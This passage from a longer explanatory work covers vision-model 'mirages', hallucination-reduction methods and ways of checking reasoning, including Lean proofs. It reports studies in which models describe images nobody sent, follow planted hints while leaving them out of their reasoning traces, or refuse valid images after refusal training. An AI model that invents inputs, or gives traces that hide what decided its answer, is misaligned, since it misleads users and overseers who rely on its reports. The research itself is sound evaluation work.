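The denominator of this fraction is the language prior, the probability of the answer given the question alone. If a wrong answer has a strong prior, the model can choose it even when the ratio is higher for the right answer.

A test called POPE shows the influence of such expectations. Models answer yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Chen and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, was right 83.5% of the time when the absent objects were chosen at random, but 76.0% when they were objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. The newer Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell less, from 87.4% to 84.9%.

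The picture may also contradict the text. If a customer writes "my refundable ticket" above a photograph of a non-refundable one, the conflict rule should rank the photograph above the text. The airline's booking record should rank above both, since a photograph can be out of date or show someone else's ticket.

### Descriptions of pictures nobody sent

In *Mirage* (March 2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked models 200 questions in 20 categories, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", without giving them any image. GPT-5 judged the responses, and a response counted as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed uncertainty. The models tested, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages over 60% of the time on average.

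The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave a Texas license plate number, BYR 3342, and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues treat mirages as distinct from hallucinations, because the model invents the input and its final answer may still be right. Under the reference-world definition, a description of a nonexistent picture is a hallucination, because it is false even if the final answer is right. Counting mirages separately is still useful, because the remedy is usually to provide the missing picture.

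The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common results, but diseases were more common in total and included heart attacks and melanoma. They wrote in the prompt that one image was attached, so the experiment resembles a failed upload in software that still adds a note about the attachment. This may produce more mirages than a user forgetting to attach the picture.

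The mirage rate depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. Developers often tell a model to base its statements on the visual evidence, because this improves accuracy when there is a picture. With that instruction and no picture, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Consumer chat apps detected missing pictures more often than the programming interfaces did, but adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage.

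Some newer versions had higher mirage rates than the versions they replaced. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so operators should rerun the test on the model they use now. Humanity's First Exam showed that vision is still a weakness in late-2026 models.

### Calculating the mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also gave four models six standard tests of image and video understanding, with and without the visual material. They define a mirage score as

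$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}$$

A model that scores 0.80 with images and 0.60 without them has a mirage score of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75, meaning it keeps three-quarters of its accuracy without the images. The four models kept 70% to 80% on average. The average for individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests towards the top.

These figures include points from lucky guesses. One of the medical tests, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, which a coin would get right half the time. If a model scores 70% on such a test with images, flipping a coin without them would give it a mirage score of 0.71. With four options per question, chance alone gives 0.25, which a tester can subtract from both accuracies:

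$$\frac{0.60-0.25}{0.80-0.25} = 0.64$$

The paper also gives enough data to calculate scores for three models on three of the tests. Each cell shows accuracy without and with images, followed by the mirage score:

| Test | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 43.8% → 61.5% (0.71) | 44.9% → 63.5% (0.71) | 32.1% → 68.8% (0.47) |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 43.9% → 65.5% (0.67) | 49.2% → 65.9% (0.75) | 37.9% → 77.8% (0.49) |
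| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 47.9% → 76.0% (0.63) | 49.6% → 68.0% (0.73) | 44.6% → 81.0% (0.55) |

Gemini 3 Pro has the best accuracy with images and the worst without them, so its advantage over the other two models can't come from better guessing. The table also shows that on two of the three tests, Gemini 3 Pro gained more points from images than it scored without them, which conflicts with one of the paper's main claims, that the reverse is true for every model.

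### Does a guessable test show that the model isn't looking?

A high mirage score shows that many questions are guessable, but it doesn't show that a model ignores an image when it has one. Someone who knows that most bananas are yellow can guess a banana's color without looking, but will probably still look at one on the table. In the 0.60 and 0.80 example, images turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least 20% of the questions, and the model may have used them on all the others. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that models never use images.

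Their own data contain good evidence that models use the images. They removed every question that any of the three models in the table had answered correctly without its image, which left about a quarter of each test. On the remaining 428 MMMU-Pro questions, GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% correctly with images and Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.8%. Both had missed all of these questions without the images, and new guesses would not produce scores that high.

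On the 240 remaining microscopy questions, however, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. The filter may be partly responsible, since it keeps questions whose wording points to a wrong answer or whose answer key is wrong. Even so, a model that reads images well in one field may do badly in another.

ReXVQA is a test on chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a language model on 100,000 of the test's public practice questions, without the X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters and couldn't process images, but on held-out questions it beat every frontier model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

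This model must have learned patterns in the wording of the questions and answer options. The radiologists presumably hadn't practiced on 100,000 similar questions, and perhaps the frontier models hadn't either. The result is a strong reason not to use ReXVQA scores as evidence that a model can read X-rays, but it doesn't show that the other models ignored the X-rays they were given.

When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess, it scored lower on all three tests in the table than it did without this warning. On MMMU-Pro, the warning lowered its score in 23 of 30 subjects and raised it in five. Asadi and colleagues suggest that a model that assumes an image exists picks up hidden patterns that it doesn't use when openly guessing. The warning may also just have made the model more cautious. Either way, test designers who look for guessable questions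 by asking a model to guess will miss some of them.

In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of mirages inside two open models that did have an image. They labeled a response "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words without the image. They paired each of these with a response to a rephrased version of the question for which the model, when run without the image, had said it couldn't see one. On radiology questions, a classifier that used the difference between the two responses' internal values identified the mirage-like one at least 96% of the time. This doesn't show that the model ignored the image, because a response gets the same label if the model uses the image and reaches the answer it would have guessed without it.

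Swapping the picture tests this more directly. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays and documents, paired with unsuitable images. The model answered as if the image supported the question 73.9% of the time when the image was blank, but only 23.7% of the time when it came from a different field. So this model usually responds to what a picture shows. With a wrong picture from the same field, such as another patient's X-ray, the rate was 37.5%.

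### Contrastive decoding

Contrastive decoding reduces the influence of language expectations without any training. For each token, the model calculates one set of scores $z$ with the clean image $v$ and another with a noisy copy $v'$. The software then computes the probabilities as

$$p = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,z(v) - \alpha\,z(v')\big]$$

The noisy copy hides most of the detail, so the second set of scores mostly reflects expectations. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula amounts to squaring each token's clean-image probability, dividing by its noisy-image probability and rescaling. Here is the banana again, with a third possible answer:

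| Answer | Noisy image | Clean image | After contrast | After contrast, with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow (false) | 90% | 55% | 13% | 15% |
| green (true) | 9.9% | 43% | 72% | 85% |
| blue (false) | 0.1% | 2% | 15% | 0% |

The method corrects the answer but also raises "blue" from 2% to 15%, because dividing by a tiny probability exaggerates small differences. Implementations therefore often discard tokens that were already improbable. In the last column, the cutoff is a tenth of the top token's clean-image probability. The cutoff can't help when the noise distorts the scores of plausible tokens.

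Chen and colleagues measured the effect of a common version called VCD. On LLaVA-1.5, it raised accuracy on POPE from 79.8% to 82.3% but lowered the score on MMBench, a broader test of image understanding, from 64.2 to 55.1. On Qwen2.5-VL, POPE accuracy rose from 86.1% to 87.3% while the MMBench score fell from 81.1 to 69.2. VCD also increased the time per token from 28.5 to 62.8 milliseconds, because the model processes two images.

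The developers of a competing method made these measurements, and their POPE figures for VCD on Qwen2.5-VL match another method's in every column, which suggests a copying mistake. But MMBench scores fell by at least nine points on all three models they tested, so an operator should check ordinary questions as well as hallucination tests before turning VCD on.

The competing method, ResDec, reuses scores that the model has already calculated for earlier tokens, so it needs no second image. It took 29.1 milliseconds per token. With Qwen2.5-VL, it scored 90.2% on POPE and 82.6 on MMBench.

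Another approach makes the model rely more on the image. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, estimated how much each part of the input contributed to each token, and found that hallucinations often occurred when the image contributed little. Their method adjusts the model's internal values at every token to increase the image's contribution. With it, 42.7% of LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned an invented object, down from 52%, but the captions also covered fewer of the objects that were there (72%, down from 75.2%). On Qwen2.5-VL, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 25.6% to 21.2%, and coverage rose slightly. The method runs several optimization steps for each token, so it is likely to be slow.

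### Combining models token by token

The ensembles in the previous section mostly combined finished answers. In *Beyond Single Models*, Li and colleagues instead combine several vision-language models' probabilities for each token, using weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1:

$$p(\text{next token}) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i\, p_i(\text{next token})$$

The ATED method sets each model's weight separately for every token. It starts with the most confident model and adds others only if that makes the combined probabilities more concentrated. It can't correct a model that is confidently wrong, because that model gets the most weight. All the models must also share a vocabulary, which rules out many combinations.

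Combining models with equal weights can worsen performance. Adding the weaker InstructBLIP to LLaVA-1.5 this way lowered the score on MME, a broad test of perception and reasoning, from 1,715 to 1,438. With ATED's weights, the pair scored 1,718, and adding a third model raised the score to 1,788.

On POPE, the three-model version of ATED compares with the best result from any single model and decoding method as follows:

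| Absent objects | Best single model | Three models, without contrastive decoding | Three models, with contrastive decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.5% | 88.7% | 89.8% |
| Common in the dataset | 85.2% | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Common alongside the objects shown | 83.2% | 78.9% | 83.0% |

The ensemble gained at most 1.5 points over the best single model, and only with contrastive decoding. It did better on captions of up to 64 tokens, where 11.4% of its captions contained invented objects, compared with 19.4% for the best single model. With a limit of 512 tokens, 34.0% of the ensemble's captions contained invented objects, compared with 39.4% for the best of its three members. But 17.1% of all the objects the ensemble mentioned were invented, compared with 11.8% for that member, so its invented objects seem to have been concentrated in fewer captions.

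Three models that each process a clean and a noisy image need six passes per token instead of one, plus the search for weights. A coarser search cut the total time by 93%, with some loss of accuracy, so the finest search must have taken far longer than running the models. All these models are old and have about 7 billion parameters. A single newer model would probably make better use of the same compute.

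### Training a model to decline

Ahmed and colleagues explain why ordinary training allows mirages. They compare the best model that uses the image $V$ with the best model that uses only the question $Q$. The difference in their average training loss on the answer $A$ is

$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

where $H$ measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer and $I$ is the information that the image adds. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If yes and no are equally common, ignoring the image costs the model 1 bit per answer. If 90% of the answers are "no", it costs only 0.47 bits, so training gives the model less reason to look. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model never practices declining to answer about them.

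Their method, published in October 2026, has two stages. The first trains the projection between the image encoder and the language model to match each question with its own image instead of a wrong one. The second trains the language model to give the usual answer when a question comes with the right image, and to refuse when it comes with a blank image, a wrong image from the same field or a wrong image from another field. The training set had 3,000 questions, each in all four versions, for a total of 12,000 examples.

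The researchers applied this to ten open models, repeating the training for some of them to make 15 versions in total. On 1,000 new questions with unsuitable images, it cut mirage rates from between 0.450 and 0.882 to between 0.029 and 0.181. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's results, averaged over four training runs, show where errors remained:

| Response | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mirage with a blank image | 73.9% | 0.4% |
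| Mirage with a wrong image from another field | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Mirage with a wrong image from the same field | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Refusal with the right image | 2.6% | 14.8% |

The training also made the models refuse some valid images, at rates that varied a lot between runs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of them, although its accuracy stayed close to the original. One run of another model, InternVL3-8B, had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of valid images and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

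Whether the training is worthwhile depends on how often customers send unsuitable images. Suppose ten of every 1,000 images are unsuitable, split equally among the three kinds. Based on the averages above, training would prevent about 3.6 mirages and cause about 121 needless refusals, or about 34 for each mirage prevented. That might be acceptable for X-rays but not for suitcases. Ordinary software can also detect missing and blank images before they reach the model. Most of the remaining unsuitable images would be the right kind of image but the wrong one, and training helped least with those.

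The choice of training examples matters a great deal. Ahmed and colleagues retrained the language part of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different sets of examples:

| Training examples | Mirage, blank | Mirage, same field | Mirage, other field | Refusal, right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
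| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four versions | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

An operator who fine-tunes a vision-language model only on good examples from its own customers could therefore make mirages much more common. Preventing this required training the model on unsuitable images, because general refusal training didn't work.

After training, the model needs no extra computation per answer. Some alternatives need no training, but they also lead to refusals of valid images. Instructing Qwen2.5-VL-7B to abstain when the image doesn't support the question lowered its mirage rate to 7.0% but made it refuse 38.0% of valid images. Using a separate model to check whether the image matched the question lowered the mirage rate to 6.0%, with 25.8% of valid images refused. One of the trained versions had the same mirage rate and refused more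 valid images, 29.2%, but answered more of the valid questions correctly, 45.4% against 38.4%.

The true mirage rates are probably lower than these figures. When people checked a sample of responses, they agreed with only about 60% of the AI judge's mirage verdicts, though the judge caught nearly all the mirages that people found.

Training that relies on AI judges can also teach a model to hedge instead of using the image. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues added phrases such as "appears to be" to 96 descriptions without changing their claims. Three AI judges gave the edited versions slightly higher scores, although their verdicts on whether a description was a hallucination changed in only a few cases. After training on answers that AI judges preferred, LLaVA-1.5 hedged 2.3 times as often. An operator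 who doesn't count hedged claims as hallucinations would record this extra hedging as an improvement.

### Image questions in Google's FACTS tests

Google's FACTS tests allow a rough comparison between factuality with images and with text. The image part combines reading a picture with knowledge of the world. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these accuracies for the four models with the highest overall scores in late 2025:

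| Model | Images | Supplied documents | Stored knowledge | Web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |

All four models scored lowest on the image part. This doesn't prove that images make models less accurate, because each part has different questions and models may miss some image questions because they lack the knowledge. The overall score is an unweighted average of the four parts, so it can hide a weakness in one of them. Gemini 3 Pro led Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost seven points overall, but their image scores differed by no more than the margin of error, about 3.6 points.

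In March 2026 the best image score was still Gemini 2.5 Pro's 46.9%, according to The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter on AI benchmarks. On the other parts, GPT-5.2 had the best score for supplied documents (76.2%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best scores for stored knowledge (78.9%) and web search (85.6%). Much stronger models have appeared since then, so these scores are a poor guide to what the best current models can do.

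### Testing with the right image, a blank one, a wrong one and none

The airline can test its own chatbot with a few hundred customer questions that came with pictures and have known answers. It asks each question in four versions:

| Image | Desired response | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The right one | The correct answer | The model misreads details or refuses too readily |
| A blank one | Point out that the image is blank and ask for another | The model answers from expectations |
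| A wrong one | Point out that the image doesn't fit the question | The model doesn't compare the image with the question |
| None | Ask for the image | The model, or the prompt, assumes that an image arrived |

Some wrong images should be obviously unrelated, such as a beach, and others should be of the right kind, such as another customer's ticket. For the second kind, the question must include something the model can check, such as the passenger's name, or the model can't detect that the ticket belongs to someone else. A person should review each pair of question and image, since a wrong image sometimes happens to show what the question asks about. Ahmed and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on 46 of 140 responses to wrong images from the same field, compared with 13 of 140 responses to blank images.

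The test should use the same interface and instructions as the live chatbot, including any line that announces an attachment. The judge also needs information about what the image showed. For Ahmed and colleagues' untrained models, a judge given only the responses reported mirage rates of 70.0% to 97.9%, while the main judge reported 45.0% to 88.2%. The first judge's rates were much higher because it also counted responses that correctly described the wrong image.

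A confident answer given with a blank image or no image counts as a failure, even if it matches the answer key. Suppose the chatbot gets 160 of 200 questions right with the right image, and without any image it answers 50 confidently and gets 40 of those right. Its mirage score of 0.25 (40/160) looks low, but its mirage rate, the share of all questions it answers confidently without an image, is 25% (50/200). The mirage rate matters more for a customer whose upload failed.

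None of the four versions proves that the model read the right image, because it may have guessed. To check, the airline can edit one detail so that the correct answer changes, such as replacing a refundable fare code with a non-refundable one. If the chatbot still says the ticket is refundable, it either misread the code or never used it. Enlarging the code and asking again may show which happened.

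## Checking the reasoning behind an answer

Editing the fare code in a photograph shows whether the chatbot used it, but somebody has to prepare the edited photograph. If the model writes a reasoning trace, reading it is easier, but the trace is not guaranteed to be a correct or complete record of how the model reached its answer, even if it names the fare code, quotes the rule and arrives at a refund. Models can also write convincing traces about images that nobody sent.

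### Readable, valid, true and faithful

A readable reasoning trace can still fail in three ways. It may contain an invalid step, one that doesn't follow from what came before. It may rely on a false premise. Or it may be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect what actually produced the answer.

Suppose a customer asks whether a ticket is refundable, and it is. The model's trace reads: "All refundable tickets allow free changes. This ticket allows free changes. So this ticket is refundable." Both premises are true and the answer is right, but the last step is invalid, because some non-refundable tickets also allow free changes. If the next customer has one of those, the same reasoning would give a wrong answer.

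Suppose the trace reads, "Customers can request the bereavement discount up to 90 days after flying. This customer flew yesterday. So this customer can request it." The logic is valid, but the airline has no such rule, and checking only whether the steps follow from each other would miss the error.

Unfaithful traces are harder to spot. Suppose a member of staff wrote earlier that the ticket is refundable, and the model repeats this, then writes a correct derivation from the fare rules. If the staff member had been wrong, the model might have repeated the mistake and written an equally tidy derivation for it. Readers can't tell this from the trace, so researchers run experiments in which they change one thing and observe the effect.

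### Planting a misleading hint

One such experiment adds a hint to the question and checks the trace for it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. The models answered each question without a hint, then with several hints that all pointed to the same wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, another presented it as the model's own choice in a previous conversation, and a third put it in a fake answer key.

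With the five kinds of written hint, the models switched to the hinted option in about a third of runs, or 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Overall, 69.7% did, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used per token had little relation to how often it acknowledged the hint.

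The share of hints acknowledged in the traces depended heavily on the type of hint. It was 79.4% for hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, but only 35.5% for those about a previous conversation. The lower figure is a concern for chatbots, since a model with a conversation history constantly has its own earlier answers as input.

These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, found acknowledgment in 82.6% of traces overall. For the professor hint it found acknowledgment in 97.3%, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 found it in 53.9%. A trace can contain a mention of the professor but no acknowledgment that the professor's opinion decided the answer, and Young had no human labels to check which judge was more accurate. Depending on the method, between 17% and 30% of the traces left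 out the hint that had changed the answer.

The experiment also doesn't show how often traces mention hints that had no effect. Those mentions would be false alarms for an operator searching traces for signs of outside influence.

Many users see only the final answer. In a companion study of 10,506 cases where a model followed a hint, Young's *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the trace and the answer separately for words related to the hint:

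| Where the words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Mentions of the hint appeared in 93.0% of GPT-OSS-120B's traces but in none of its 819 answers. Some answers may have left it out only because they were short, since the models were prompted to select one option. The keywords also included ordinary words such as "consistent" and "source", which can appear in a long trace for other reasons. Still, an airline that stores only its chatbot's answers would lose much of the evidence about what influenced them, so it should also store the traces if its provider supplies them.

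### Changing a step

The second kind of experiment alters the trace. Suppose a prompt contains made-up facts: the grell of Dax is Mip, the torv of Mip is Sull, and the torv of Fonk is Bex. The model has to find the torv of the grell of Dax. It writes "Mip" as its first step and "Sull" as its answer. The tester changes "Mip" to "Fonk" and lets the model continue. If the answer becomes "Bex", the model used the written step.

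Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on chains of two to six steps. Editing the text of a step moved Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases. They also left the text alone and replaced the model's internal values at that step with values from a run in which the step was different. This moved the answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they replaced the values at a random position.

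They conclude that text editing overstates how much models rely on their written steps. That may be true, but part of the gap between the two tests could come from internal replacements that didn't work. When they used the internal method on the original fact in the prompt, which the model must have needed, the answer changed only 83% of the time.

The smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps, and its rate fell from 68.4% on two-step problems to 29.7% on six-step ones. So some of the steps in a long trace from a weak model may not affect its answer. However, these were artificial lookup problems, and the researchers used only runs that were originally correct and properly formatted.

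An answer that stays the same when the reasoning is altered is harder to interpret. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps, false mathematical facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning traces of nine open-weight models, on problems that all of them had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, often after writing something like "Wait, that's not quite right". Their answers stayed the same because they had read the altered step and rejected it.

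A trace may also repeat information. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, and attributes this to redundancy. So if the answer changes to the predicted value, the model used the step, but if the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, corrected it or found the same information elsewhere.

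Von Recum and colleagues also had another model paraphrase unfinished reasoning traces without changing their content. This removed many expressions of doubt and lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change they tested. Rewriting a trace to sound more confident before the model has finished may remove phrases that help it catch mistakes.

### Does more reasoning mean less hallucination?

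It depends on the model and the subject. Fan and colleagues ran several models on HalluHard with and without reasoning. These are the hallucination rates without web search, with GPT-5.2 at its default effort:

| Field | GPT-5.2, without → with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 46.4% → 33.5% | 56.4% → 55.7% |
| Research questions | 79.4% → 75.3% | 90.1% → 88.6% |
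| Medical guidelines | 72.7% → 74.0% | 89.0% → 88.1% |
| Coding | 36.8% → 32.2% | 67.8% → 74.6% |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.2 most on legal cases and not at all on medical guidelines. This may be because a model can work out part of the answer to a legal problem, but can't work out what a particular guideline recommends if it never learned that guideline. DeepSeek's model gained almost nothing from reasoning and did worse on code.

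Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on the legal cases. GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Most of its improvement came from switching reasoning on, since the rate fell by only 3.1 points between low and high effort. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 46.2% at low effort to 44.8% at high. They didn't test Claude with reasoning off, so its overall improvement can't be compared with GPT-5.2's.

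Longer reasoning also led to answers with more claims. For Claude, the number of claims available to judge rose from 1,184 at low effort to 1,454 at high effort, with at most five taken from each answer. The rate of false claims was slightly lower at high effort, but their number works out at about 650 instead of about 550, so a user who reads whole answers would have met more of them.

Reasoning can also change how often a model declines to answer. On short questions about obscure facts, GPT-5.2 declined more often with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often with reasoning.

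Earlier reasoning models often got worse at abstaining. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, cites a 2025 test on 20 datasets in which training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Ravikumar blames training rewards that depend only on the final answer, which again encourage guessing. In another experiment Ravikumar cites, training a model on school mathematics made it more likely to call unavailable software tools, although the problems involved no tools.

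The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models, and developers have since trained models to be more honest about what they don't know. Calls to missing tools also increased when researchers prompted a model to reason, without extra training, so the reward can't be the whole explanation.

### Machine-checked proofs of open problems

Language models can evidently produce very long chains of correct reasoning, so their written reasoning is not always just plausible-sounding text. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand AI agents had proved, in 88 hours, that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that converting the proof into the formal language Lean and checking it there took another 17 hours. Quanta Magazine also reported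 the Lean check. A proof of that length fails if a single essential step is wrong, so the check is evidence that the whole chain of reasoning was correct.

OpenAI had already published ten other results in mathematics and computer science in August, each with a Lean proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 written assessments of these results and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result, though one reviewer wanted several steps of one proof spelled out before calling it verified.

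These successes are weaker evidence about unchecked reasoning. The Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 130 billion tokens, and the report is 166 pages long. At 500 tokens a page, that is more than a million tokens written for every token in the report. The published work was heavily selected, while a customer reading a chatbot's first attempt sees output that hasn't been. The proofs also don't show that traces are faithful, because a proof can be valid however the model came up with it. That is a large part of a proof's appeal, since nobody has to trust the model's account of its own thinking.

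### What Lean checks and what it leaves to people

In Lean, the author writes both the theorem and its proof as computer code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the definitions, the earlier theorems and the axioms (statements that Lean accepts without proof). The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones and describes increasingly strict checks:

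1. **See whether the kernel accepts the proof.** The editor shows a double check mark. An earlier result that the proof relies on may still contain "sorry", a placeholder that makes Lean assume something without proof.
2. **List the axioms.** Lean has three standard ones. Any other entry is an extra assumption, and a hidden "sorry" shows up here.
3. **Recheck the stored proof.** A separate tool runs it through the kernel again, which catches some bugs and tricks that bypass the first check.
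4. **Compare it with a trusted statement.** Someone writes the theorem in a separate file. A tool called comparator confirms that the submission proves exactly that theorem, using several independently written kernels.

The second check is worth the few seconds it takes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit that rejected 19 of 44 proofs from one model because they relied on the placeholder.

After all four checks, a person still has to decide whether the formal statement says what its author meant. Lean will accept a proof of this, for example:

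$$\text{for every natural number } n, \text{ if } n < 0 \text{ then } n = 7$$

A statement about natural numbers below zero is true but tells us nothing, because there are no such numbers. Real cases are less obvious. In a formalization about the physics of gases, a theorem referred to a class of functions that contained only the zero function. Lean accepted it, and a human reviewer caught the problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) checked five popular sets of Lean problems and found 398 defects that software could confirm, including theorems with conditions that nothing can meet.

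Careful experts make these mistakes too. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand and reviewed every translation. AI models then audited the translations and found mistakes in 11 of them. In seven other cases the translation was faithful but the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. One bound fails when a certain quantity equals 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and the theorem would then require a positive probability to be at most zero.

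Even when a Lean statement correctly translates a paper's theorem, the theorem can fall short of the advertised result, and a proof checker cannot detect this. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the Lean statement, the paper's theorem and the advertised achievement. OpenAI's September proof covers fluids driven by an outside force, whereas most people who speak of "the Navier–Stokes problem" mean the version without one.

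### Five checks, roughly from weakest to strongest

1. **Recompute.** Work out the answer again by another route, preferably with ordinary software. A short program can apply the airline's refund percentage to the ticket price without arithmetic slips. It won't notice that the percentage is out of date. Asking the same model again is a weaker version, because the model may repeat its mistake.
2. **Test against cases.** Apply the reasoning to cases with known answers. One non-refundable ticket that allows free changes refutes the first trace in this section. Passing proves much less. The formula $n^2+n+41$ gives a prime number for every $n$ from 0 to 39, then fails at 40, where it gives $41^2$. If a program goes wrong on one input in 1,000, then 100 random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time.
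3. **Remove the evidence.** Delete the fare rule from the context and ask again. If the chatbot gives the same answer and cites the same rule, it probably wasn't relying on the document.
4. **Alter a step.** Change one step, predict the new answer and let the model continue. If the provider doesn't allow edits to the trace, change the corresponding fact in the prompt instead.
5. **Verify the argument.** A person or a program checks every premise against its source and every step against the ones before it.

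The third and fourth checks show what an answer depends on, but not whether it is true, since a model can depend heavily on a false rule. These checks are most useful for finding out whether a system will respond when the rules or facts change.

Another model can do part of the fifth check. Von Recum and colleagues asked models to find the first mistake in faulty traces. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, found it 92% of the time in problems about tracking shuffled objects and 64% of the time in problems about sorting words, compared with 62% and 35% for the older GPT-4. These rates are high enough for a model to choose which answers a person should read first, but too low for it to replace the person.

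Human reviewers also need an accurate copy of what they are checking. One early review of OpenAI's August proofs reported an error in a formula, then withdrew the claim. The software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over a symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success.

### Law, medicine, code and mathematics

| Field | Checks to start with | What a person still has to judge |
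|---|---|---|
| Law | Open each cited source and find the supporting passage; change one important fact and see whether the conclusion changes | Whether the source is in force and applies to this case |
| Medicine | Recalculate doses in ordinary software; compare each recommendation with the current guideline; remove a test result and ask again | Whether the guideline suits this patient |
| Code | Confirm that every package exists; run the program on normal and odd inputs; prove critical parts correct | Whether the tests and specification describe what users need |
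| Mathematics | Look for counterexamples; then use a proof checker | Whether the formal statement says what was meant |

In legal work, someone still needs to open the sources even when the model reasons for longer. About a quarter of GPT-5.2's claims on the legal cases failed Fan and colleagues' check, even at high reasoning effort. Testing the reasoning by changing a fact suits legal work because lawyers often know which facts should decide a case. If a contract is void because the buyer was 17, changing the age to 30 should change the model's conclusion.

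Software can exactly repeat the calculations in a medical answer, but it can only compare the recommendations with a guideline. Reasoning didn't improve GPT-5.2's results on medical guidelines, so that comparison is still needed even when the reasoning trace is long and looks careful. A clinician should approve anything that affects treatment.

Code is easier to check because a computer can run it. In HalluHard's coding tasks, models called nonexistent functions more often than they invented packages, and such a call usually fails the first time a test runs it. A proof can go further than a test. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes an AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's tests and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Few chatbot operators need that much assurance, but it may be worth the effort for a small program that decides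 who gets a refund.

*AI4SLT* (2026), a project that used AI to formalize part of statistics, recommends reviewing each mathematical statement before anyone tries to prove it. Three wrong statements survived several rounds of review by the AI, which kept failing to finish the proofs and proposing bigger rewrites. A person found the problem by constructing counterexamples. If a capable system repeatedly fails to prove a statement, the statement may be false.

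## Deciding when the system should decline to answer

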